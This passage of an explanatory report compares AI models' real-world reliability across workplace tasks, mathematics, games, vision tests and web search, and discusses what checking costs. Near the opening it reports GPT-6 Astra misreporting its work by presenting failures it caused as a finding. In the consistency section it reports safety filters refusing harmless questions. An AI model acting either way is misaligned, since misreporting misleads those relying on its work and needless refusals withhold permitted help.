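Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the model can take over 65% of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic despite having many examples of Epoch's house style, whereas a staff designer drew a clean, simple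 chart.

The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required them to pick up a pattern from examples or exercise judgement. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none met the employee standard.

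### Whether longer tasks are harder

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures length by how long people need to finish a task, and estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes on tasks of different lengths. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied this method to other benchmarks. The best models of the day had horizons of an hour or more on many coding and reasoning tests, but only about two minutes on tests of operating a computer. METR thought poor tools might partly explain the shorter horizon.

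The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index, which records how long each professional took, and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. In programming, a longer task usually means more steps of a familiar kind, each of which can go wrong. In freelance work, length partly reflects how slowly people work by hand. A person may need hours for an illustration that a model generates in minutes, while a short music transcription job requires listening skills that the model lacks.

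This check is limited because even Fable 5 succeeded on only 38 projects, which leaves few in each length group. Success may still turn out to fall with project length as models complete more projects. For now, a time horizon measured on software gives little indication of how long a job a model can handle in architecture or audio.

### Mathematics without a published answer

Unsolved mathematics problems are a strong test of whether models do more than recite, because a model can't have memorised the answers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt each, so the model made at least partial progress on roughly one in eleven.

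OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proofs, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians have to find any such errors in the rest by reading them.

Other companies report similar results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also reports a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours.

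The search for unusual elliptic curves shows a limit of current AI systems. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches between August and November raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. AI systems have been very good at extending an existing method, but whether ranks can grow indefinitely is still unknown, and answering that question seems to need a different approach.

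These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models are close to lookup tables. They fit the middle form of the claim better, because mathematics is a training niche where a program can check much of the work. Some observers expect the progress to spread anyway. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for shortening a forecast. Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. AI development resembles mathematics in that researchers can often measure quickly whether a change worked, but forecasting the same progress in every field requires a larger extrapolation.

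Models seem much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked them to choose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, and this was the best of several models, so part of its score may be luck. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reports that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

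The test was small, with 92 pairs from one field, and experts also disagree with each other about research proposals. But the result matches what Hong and colleagues saw at Epoch, where models suggested promising research directions and then struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and they score higher by finishing levels in fewer actions, measured against human play. When the foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best models scored below 1%.

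| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, March 2026 | under 1% | not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | not given | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | not applicable |

The 99.9% comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the 79% from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). An analysis by MindStudio, a software vendor, says the adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. That is a fair way to test a product that normally works like this, but a poor way to compare companies, because OpenAI's launch chart set its new result beside older models that had played without the same help. On the standard setup, Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra.

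A rise from under 1% to 70% or more in eight months is fast on either setup, and few people would call these games programming. According to MindStudio, the ARC Prize team sees the result as a real step change in interactive reasoning but not as proof of general intelligence. A sceptic can also say that companies tend to train for famous tests. Once the style of game is public, a company can build thousands of similar games, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic did so.

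Working out a small game's rules in one session is different from improving at a complicated game over many sessions. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which a model plays the board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly and can learn from its mistakes. As of July, Epoch AI had seen little evidence of such learning. In Anthropic's robotics study, by contrast, newer models improved a good deal over repeated attempts at an invented pinball-like game. The pinball game gives quick feedback on a simple action, whereas a bad decision in a long board game may not hurt the player until much later, when many other decisions could also be the cause. Epoch AI's result predates GPT-6 and Fable 5.2, so it may already be out of date.

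Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that, within six months, the best models went from struggling at the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The improvement came from newer models, not from models learning from their own play. A company expects an employee to improve over six months, and a better score from the next release is only a partial substitute for that.

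### Easy questions and consistency

AI systems have helped mathematicians make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but models of the same generation still miscount coffee mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around that contrast. One question shows a photograph and asks how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

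The researchers started from mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five strong models got it wrong at least once in four tries and at least three of four people got it right. They then wrote variants, for example by changing names or the layout of a picture. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Models answered each question six times, without search or the ability to run code, and another model marked the answers.

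The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the stricter consistency score, a model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in all. The same five models averaged 86%. The stricter rule widens small gaps. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on consistency (63.0% against 92.4%). About 4 of those points come from refusals, where Opus's safety filters blocked a harmless question.

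Models mostly don't fail all four variants in a family, as they should if they lacked the skill it tests. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of individual questions correctly on all four tries. If its failures were scattered at random, it would get all four variants right in about 77% of families (0.938⁴), close to the measured 80.5%. Failing one variant is therefore a weak predictor of how the model will do on the others. Some pictures are hard for nearly every model, though. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and rarely missed the other three.

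Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the best models, although the test's name suggests that people would do better. All four people were right on 86 of the 136 questions, or 63%, while GPT-6.2 Astra was right four times out of four on 97.5% of its questions. This comparison is rough because the four were different people working without calculators, and nobody measured how consistently one person would answer 16 times. People and models usually got different questions wrong. People were weakest on logic and symbol manipulation and strongest on pictures, and models showed the reverse order.

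About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. The two largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). Images appear in 58% of the questions, so models answered these wrong at least about twice as often as the rest. In another 8% of wrong answers, the models answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, as reasoning models did with altered puzzles in earlier studies.

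When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its consistency fell by 42.4 points on mathematics and symbol questions but by only 3.1 on vision questions. Extra thinking can't recover a detail the model misread at the start. The reasoning skills that companies build with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code therefore seem to carry over poorly to vision.

Other vision tests give similar results, with one exception. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), before GPT-6 Astra was added, all eight models failed the same 16% of 2,876 visual questions on every one of three runs. For counting questions, the share was 61.8%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed answers about everyday scenes and traced 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something the picture doesn't show directly, and 5% to abstract reasoning. But in *HumanVQA* (2026), nine or more of the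 11 strong models gave wrong answers to only 2 of the 518 questions that people found easy. Researchers have to search for pictures that are easy for people but hard for every model.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had already failed, so 86% is not an estimate of how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions. The gap in vision is also closing. GPT-6 Astra, from September, was consistent on 73.9% of the vision families, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, on 90.2%.

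### Which properties of a task matter

Most of these tests leave out the parts of a job that come before the instructions. Brand and Burnham (February 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and the similar APEX-Agents in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expected progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but thought the tasks were too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do the whole job. A freelancer's client has already decided what to buy, written the brief and collected the files. In an office, those steps can be most of the work. Missing context also held back the agents in the simulated delivery company.

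The properties in the table overlap. An open mathematics problem, for example, is clearly stated, written in symbols and easier to check than a design. The tests therefore can't show how much each property matters on its own.

| Property of the task | Models do better | Models do worse | What the tests mostly leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the goal | Data analysis and basic charts at Epoch AI | Designing a graphic or an experiment | Deciding what the goal should be |
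| Agreement on what is correct | Proofs, rule-based games | Choosing between research proposals | Work whose value appears only years later |
| Context | Everything needed is in the prompt or files | The purpose of a rule goes unstated | Colleagues, customers and past decisions |
| Form of the material | Text, symbols, documents | Counting and locating objects in pictures, music | Most physical work |
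| Length | Long jobs that software speeds up, such as digital art | Short jobs that need a missing skill, such as transcribing music | Projects that last months |
| Need for consistency | One good answer is enough (96–98%) | Every answer must be right (86%) | Thousands of repetitions of the same task |
| Learning during the job | Small games with quick feedback | A long board game over many sessions | Months of practice in one workplace |

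## How language models compare with search engines

Most of the tests outside programming compared models with professionals. For everyday questions, the usual alternative to a model is a search engine, which is free, covers nearly every subject and has had about 30 years of development. If models are no better than search engines for finding information, people outside programming have one less reason to use them.

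### One question in three systems

The question "How much cargo can a 2020 Toyota 4Runner carry?" has two correct answers, one with the rear seats up and a much larger one with them folded down.

A search engine does most of its work before anyone asks. A program called a crawler follows links across the web and copies each page it reaches. Another program builds an index, which lists the pages that contain each word. When the question arrives, the engine finds pages that appear in the lists for "4Runner" and "cargo", then ranks them by how well they match and how trustworthy they seem. Companies keep most of their ranking rules secret, but Google's original one, PageRank, counts links as votes:

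score(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(q)/links(q)

N is the number of pages, d is a constant (usually 0.85), and the sum covers every page q that links to page p. A page scores highly if high-scoring pages link to it and don't link to many others. The user sees a list of links with short extracts. Someone who opens two or three of them will probably notice two cargo figures and work out which one matters.

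A model answering from its weights (parameters) does not open any web pages. It writes the answer one token at a time, and usually gives the figure that training made most probable after that question. If the training text gave a car's luggage capacity with the seats up more often than with them folded, the model may state only the seats-up figure, even to someone who needs the other one.

A model that searches the web before answering combines the two methods. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied this in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The model first decides whether to search at all. If it does, it cuts the user's message down to a short query, reads the results, and often searches again using words from those results. The median was two to four queries per request, depending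 on the platform. The model then writes an answer from the results and its own memory, with links to some of the pages.

Models differ greatly in how often they search the web. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of 1,000 requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 825 of the same requests. Amani and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat. Its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made. Two people who ask different models the same question may therefore get answers in much the same style, one from the web and the other from the model's memory.

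| | Search engine | Model answering from its weights | Model that searches first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees when no good source exists | Weak or irrelevant links | A fluent answer that may be a guess | A fluent answer that cites weak pages or none |
| Clues to reliability that survive | Publisher, date, agreement or disagreement between pages | Any doubt the model expresses | Links, for readers who open them |

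Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, point out that a search results page shows who published each page and whether separate sources agree. Readers use these clues without effort, so they are easy to overlook. A language model's answer merges the sources into a single account and reduces the links to something like footnotes.

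Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini model writes above search results, sometimes cite no sources. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and collected 3,481 overviews, of which 327 cited nothing. The share without citations was 6.4% for questions with a low risk of harm and 17.6% for high-risk ones, such as those about possible emergencies. The overviews without sources also tended to answer longer questions.

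### The view that a model is a compressed search engine

In late 2023 Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, described language models as "extremely flexible, fuzzy, compressed search engines" (quoted in Willison, 2023). Howard thought this made them amazingly powerful, given enough data. But he expected them to fail at fairly simple puzzles that require trying something and backtracking, such as colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour, unless their training included something similar.

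The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2024), drew a looser comparison. He wrote that the models look like search and like better databases, but are wrong often enough that a company can't just give people an empty box and the raw output. Unlike Howard, who was describing what a model is, Evans was describing what makes a usable product.

The word "compressed" is close to literally accurate. A compression program can use a model's predictions to store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This is one bit when p is 0.5 and 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. Pretraining minimises the same quantity, apart from the base of the logarithm, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better.

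A language model's weights hold far less information than its training text. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens of about four bytes each, the text took up about 60 terabytes, or 300 times as much. The best lossless compression programs shrink English only to roughly a tenth of its size, so the model has to lose most of the detail and keep what recurs.

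If a language model only retrieved what it had stored from its training documents, it should recall common material well and rare material badly, and it should confuse closely related facts. It should also have no information about events after its training, and fail whenever no document holds the answer.

The evidence on recall mostly agrees with this view. Models do better on common tasks and facts than on rare ones, though the gap has narrowed. They can also confuse neighbouring facts. In the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's seats-up figure to people who had asked for the other one. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a study by Morgan Wack and others of how models respond to false stories that had little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the stories that at least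 one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose the stories that are easiest to disprove, so the fact-checks themselves may not explain the whole gap. Pure lookup would also not have rejected 76% of the unchecked stories unless ordinary news reports contradicted most of them.

To measure how much knowledge the models' weights lack, Amani and colleagues took the requests for which each model had chosen to search and had it answer them again without web access. An automated judge scored the factual accuracy of each answer out of 5.

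| Model | Requests searched, out of 1,000 | Score with search | Same requests without search | Requests the model chose not to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Search helped three of the four models, but it slightly lowered Claude's factual score while making its answers more complete. Every model scored highest on the requests it answered from memory. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need the web, though they did not test whether searching would have raised those scores further. The judge's scores were also rough, falling within one point of people's ratings only 67% to 77% of the time.

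The evidence gives much less support to the last prediction, that a model will fail when no document contains the answer. Participants in the 2023 experiment had to find which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length. Car sites list both measurements, but probably no page gives the ratios for a particular pair. GPT-3.5 had to recall four numbers, divide twice and compare the results, and people who relied on it usually chose the right car. Even this old model was combining remembered facts with a procedure, which is more than lookup. This fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that the pretraining documents that most influenced a model's arithmetic usually showed the method rather than the answer.

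Howard's example of planning is also weaker now, because reinforcement learning on mathematics alone made some models better at planning how to move boxes. By late 2026, models had also proved mathematical results that no document contained. Howard's exception for problems similar to the training data could still cover these cases, but only if "similar" includes any problem whose solution combines familiar methods. His view would then amount to the claim that models are useful in their training niches, and would no longer describe a search engine.

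### What people do with the answers

A 2023 experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues is outdated as a test of models, but it remains one of the clearest tests of how people use them. The researchers recruited 90 people online and asked each to choose between two cars five times. Some used a search engine, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered without links.

People with the GPT-3.5 tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for those with the search engine. They asked fewer but more complex questions, and enjoyed the experience more (4.4 out of 5, against 3.1). On the first four choices, the GPT-3.5 group was right 95% of the time and the search group was right 92% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

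For the fifth choice, everyone was deliberately given a pair that included the 4Runner, for which the tool often gave the wrong cargo figure. The search group still chose correctly 93% of the time, but the tool group's accuracy fell to 47%. Of the 51 people with the tool, 30 asked only one question. All 23 who got a wrong answer chose the wrong car, and all seven who got a right answer chose the right one. Nobody went back to check the suspiciously small cargo figure, and the tool group later rated their information as reliable as the search group rated theirs.

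The researchers chose the trap question because they knew the tool failed on it, so how much that failure matters in ordinary use depends on how common such questions are. If one choice in ten were like it, the tool group would be right about 90% of the time and the search group about 92%. Many people would accept slightly lower accuracy to finish a cheap purchase in half the time, but not to choose a dose of medicine faster.

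In a second experiment, the researchers tried to restore a clue that an answer might be wrong. Another 120 participants used a GPT-3 tool, which for some of them coloured a number red when the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the hard question, 26% of people without colours chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red warnings and 58% of those who saw both red and green. The warnings helped because they led people to ask again. But the researchers had set up the hard question so that the model would be both wrong and unsure, and the tool would not warn people when the model was confidently wrong.

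A person may also want to understand a subject, which takes more than one right answer. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic from ChatGPT or Google, then wrote advice for a friend. The ChatGPT users gained shallower knowledge. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, from Science News Explores, adds that this held even when both groups received identical facts, which makes the format a likelier cause than the content. Melumad and Yun think that people learn more when they have to find and combine the sources themselves.

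According to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 evaluators who did not know how the writers had learned rated the ChatGPT group's advice as less helpful, informative and trustworthy than the web search group's. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes as a limitation that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People with something at stake might question a chatbot more closely. Shallower knowledge may also not matter to the many people who ask about gardening or tax without wanting to learn about it in depth.

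### How accurate AI search is

News is a hard subject for a model trained on an old snapshot of the web. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, for instance through a link to a page that did not support the claim. 20% had significant errors of fact or quotation.

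The assistants answered straightforward questions far more reliably than questions about developing news. Excluding problems with sourcing, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. In late May 2025, Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died in April. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

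These results have several limitations. The journalists asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible. Most users would never do this, and it makes sourcing harder. Broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies treat their work. Nobody assessed ordinary search results by the same criteria. The assistants were the free versions available in mid-2025, and on the BBC's questions, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months.

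Newer tests still find errors of this kind. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of them by hand. It found many of the answers accurate, but the chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current or stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, and their answers sometimes changed from one day to the next.

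Google's AI Overviews reach the most people, and three teams measured them in 2026. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used searches that were trending on Google, about half of them on sport. The AI company Oumi ran tests for the *New York Times* with SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). Agnoli and colleagues used their health questions, each with a list of points that doctors wanted a reply to include or leave out.

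| | Xu and colleagues | Webb | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Trending searches | Factual questions | Health |
| Quality of the answers | Not measured | 91% correct | 38% of the doctors' points |
| Claims that the cited pages supported | 89% | 67% | About 57%, counting only claims with a citation |

Part of the gap in the bottom row comes from differences in method. Xu and colleagues checked each claim against the full text of the cited pages. Oumi used only the passage that each citation pointed to, so a claim counted against Google if its support was further down the page. The health questions were also much longer than a normal search, with a median of 31 words, and the doctors' lists rewarded complete advice. The overviews earned 54% of the points for accuracy but only 22% of those for completeness. Most worryingly, when a doctor had named a false or harmful claim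 to avoid, 22% of the overviews included it.

An overview can be correct even when its citations don't support everything it says. Oumi ran 158 of its questions twice, before and after Google moved the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of overviews that were correct but contained an unsupported claim also rose, from 37% to 56%. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how accurate an overview was and how well its citations supported it. A link beside a sentence is therefore a poor guide to whether the sentence is true, unless the reader opens it.

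The teams disagreed about source quality. Xu and colleagues found that the sites in the overviews had higher credibility ratings than those on the first page of results (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). Agnoli and colleagues found the cited health pages worse than the top five results on four of six criteria, because the overviews favoured commercial publishers such as WebMD over hospitals and government agencies. The findings could both be right, because Google has especially strict rules for ranking health pages, which makes its ordinary results harder to beat on health than on sport or celebrities.

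*Deep research* tools, which search dozens of pages before writing a longer report, have the same weakness. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links usually work and lead to relevant pages, but the claims attached to the links are often inaccurate. More searching made this worse. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the linked page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's tool and 94% for Claude with search.

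None of these studies shows whether a reader would have done better with ordinary search results, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes about the Oumi tests. Websites can be wrong too. The most direct comparison is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), for which the American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

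Chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers, or about 7%. Search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%, where failure meant that every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than either, though Google's summaries got most questions right and Bing's got most of them wrong.

The chatbots' lead over search engines depends on how strictly one marks their answers. About three quarters of the answers clearly debunked the story, and nearly a fifth fell between a clear debunking and a failure. Meta AI, for example, attributed an invented story to a French magazine and did not say the story was doubtful until the sixth paragraph. Counting such answers as failures would raise the chatbots' failure rate to about a quarter. But NPR was just as lenient with search engines, passing a page if it had one sound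 link among several false ones. Google objected that the questions were rare. They also favoured chatbots, which can read a debunking in a language the user doesn't know. Mike Caulfield, a digital-literacy researcher, told NPR that this had happened with a debunking in Turkish.

### Breadth, and who does the judging

People already use models for much of what they once looked up. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) describes a British survey in which a fifth of respondents got news through AI. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) cites the Reuters Institute's international survey, which puts the figure for chatbots alone at 10%. Search engines still cover more subjects, in that hardly anyone would name one for which they are useless.

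Search engines achieve this breadth by leaving the hard parts to the reader. Someone who searches for help with a difficult landlord gets pages about tenants' rights. The engine has done its job if a good page is near the top, even if the reader picks a bad one, misunderstands the law or writes a letter that makes matters worse. If the same person asks a model to write the letter, any of these mistakes counts as a failure by the model. Search engines are useful to architects even though they could not complete any of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

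Language models and search engines both help people find things out, and the fair way to compare them is by what people end up believing and how long it takes. By that measure, people using models save time, do about as well on routine questions and sometimes better on contested ones, but are misled more when the model is wrong. Models' finished work is often poor outside programming, but it is unfair to conclude from this that they are narrower than search engines. That work should be compared with what a person with a search engine can produce, which is a much higher standard. The Remote Labor Index already uses this standard, since its freelancers presumably had search engines.

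A model that replaces the reader's judgement should be held to a stricter standard than a list of links, because few readers go on to judge its answers for themselves. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the sources. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Checking a fact behind a link takes a minute, but checking a letter or a floor plan can take much longer. Agnoli and colleagues ask Google to hold its overviews to at least the standards it already applies when it ranks health pages.

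## Why cheap checking decides where the systems can be relied on

A model that is right nine times in ten can be less useful than one that is right seven times in ten, if its mistakes take longer to find. Besides accuracy, anyone deciding whether to rely on a model's answer needs to know how long it takes to check and how much harm a missed mistake would do.

### Counting the time

A rough formula puts these quantities together:

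net time saved = p × t − r − (1 − p) × d × L

Here p is the chance that the model does the task correctly, t is the time this saves the user, and r is the time the user spends checking the answer. If the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the user misses the mistake, and L is the time lost as a result.

The two cases below are invented. In one, a programmer asks for a small feature in a project that has good tests. In the other, a lawyer asks for a brief that cites earlier court decisions.

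| | Coding task with tests | Legal brief |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Time saved by a success (t) | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Checking time (r) | 5 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Chance that a mistake slips through (d) | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Cost of a missed mistake (L) | 120 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Net time saved | about 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

The programmer gains 42 minutes, spends 5 running the tests and loses about 2 on average to mistakes the tests miss. The lawyer gains 54 minutes, spends 40 looking up and reading the cited cases, and loses 12 on average to mistakes.

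Setting the formula to zero gives the success rate above which the model is worth using, (r + dL) / (t + dL). This rate is one in six for the coding task and eight in nine for the brief, so a programmer with good tests can benefit from a fairly poor model.

People skip checks because doing so can seem to save time for quite a while. A lawyer who files every brief unread saves an hour on nine briefs in ten but loses ten hours on the other one, for an average loss of 6 minutes per brief.

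Faster checking can help more than a better model. If the lawyer's checking time falls to 20 minutes, the net saving rises to 22 minutes. A perfect model would save only 20 minutes if the lawyer still spent 40 minutes checking. The lawyer could stop checking only with good evidence that the model was perfect or nearly so. To be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one brief in 1,000, someone would have to check about 3,000 briefs and find no failures. A new version of the model would need a new test.

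The formula is crude because it treats a failed attempt as worthless, although a flawed draft often contains something usable. It also measures every loss in minutes, which makes little sense for a missed heart attack.

### Small errors in long jobs

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of its steps, and any mistake makes the whole job fail. It has a 50% chance of completing 34 steps without a mistake, but only a 13% chance of completing 100. If a check after each step catches 95% of mistakes, and the agent redoes each step until it passes, about 0.1% of steps are still wrong. The agent then has a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and a 50% chance of completing about 680.

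The check lets the agent handle jobs 20 times as long, while halving its error rate would only double the length. This is one reason coding agents can work for hours in a project with a good set of tests. Agents in the simulated business system had no such check on most of the rules in their instructions.

Real mistakes are not independent, and an agent sometimes notices an early one and goes back. Checks also tend to miss the same kind of mistake every time. If an agent has misunderstood what the job is for, every step can pass its check and the result can still be useless. This happened when a model cut couriers' bonuses without working out why the company paid them.

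### Karpathy's argument about verification

In *Verifiability*, an essay quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy predicts what AI will automate by asking whether a task can be checked. He argues that someone in the 1980s who wanted to know which jobs computers would take over should have asked which tasks, such as bookkeeping, people could specify as exact steps. With neural networks, the better question is which tasks people can verify, because training needs only a way to score attempts.

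Karpathy gives three conditions for practice of this kind: the model must be able to start a fresh attempt, it must be able to make many attempts, and an automatic process must reward the good ones. Mathematics and code meet all three and have improved quickly. Creative work, strategy and tasks that need common sense about the real world have lagged.

This argument is about training, where a verifier supplies the reward, while the net-time formula describes a person using the finished model. Checks during training raise p, and checks during use lower r and d. Tests on code can do both. In medicine, a company can train a model on examination questions with known answers, but a patient using it at home has no known answers to check against.

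People use models heavily for letters, emails and translations, although no program can tell whether a letter of condolence is any good. Some of this success comes from coverage and some from reward models, but it also helps that users can check the results quickly. People who ask for a reply to an email already know what it should contain and can read it in under a minute, and a slightly clumsy phrase does them almost no harm. If the model succeeds 80% of the time, each success saves 10 minutes, checking takes 1 minute, and one mistake in ten slips through and wastes 5 minutes, the user still saves about 7 minutes on average.

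The programmer Hasufell, who is otherwise sceptical of the models, offers a similar rule in a forum discussion of the blog post *Yet another opinion on LLMs*. Under this rule, a model is worth using when the output is trivial to verify, when the user knows the subject better than the model does, or when the answer needn't be precise. Only the first condition involves verification in Karpathy's sense. Translation meets the rule in some cases and not in others. A tourist who wants the gist of a menu doesn't need precision, but a tenant who signs a translated lease does, and can't check the translation without being able to read the original.

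Karpathy has since widened the theory. In the interview *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he says that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that a council of language models could judge even writing. But if every task counts as verifiable, the theory no longer predicts which ones will lag. A model acting as judge may also miss the same errors as the writer, and the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index proved too lenient.

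A more useful version of the theory is that a task must be verifiable and the companies must also care about it. Karpathy's example is chess, which improved a great deal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Karpathy attributes the improvement to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI had added to pretraining, though some people took it for a general advance in ability. If he is right, the improvement came from better coverage of chess in the training data. His example of a failure is the question of whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away. Strong models may recommend walking, although the car has to get there too. Anyone can easily check that answer, so a lack of verifiability can't explain the mistake. The revised theory can explain it, but is hard for outsiders to test.

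### Code that passes its tests and is wrong

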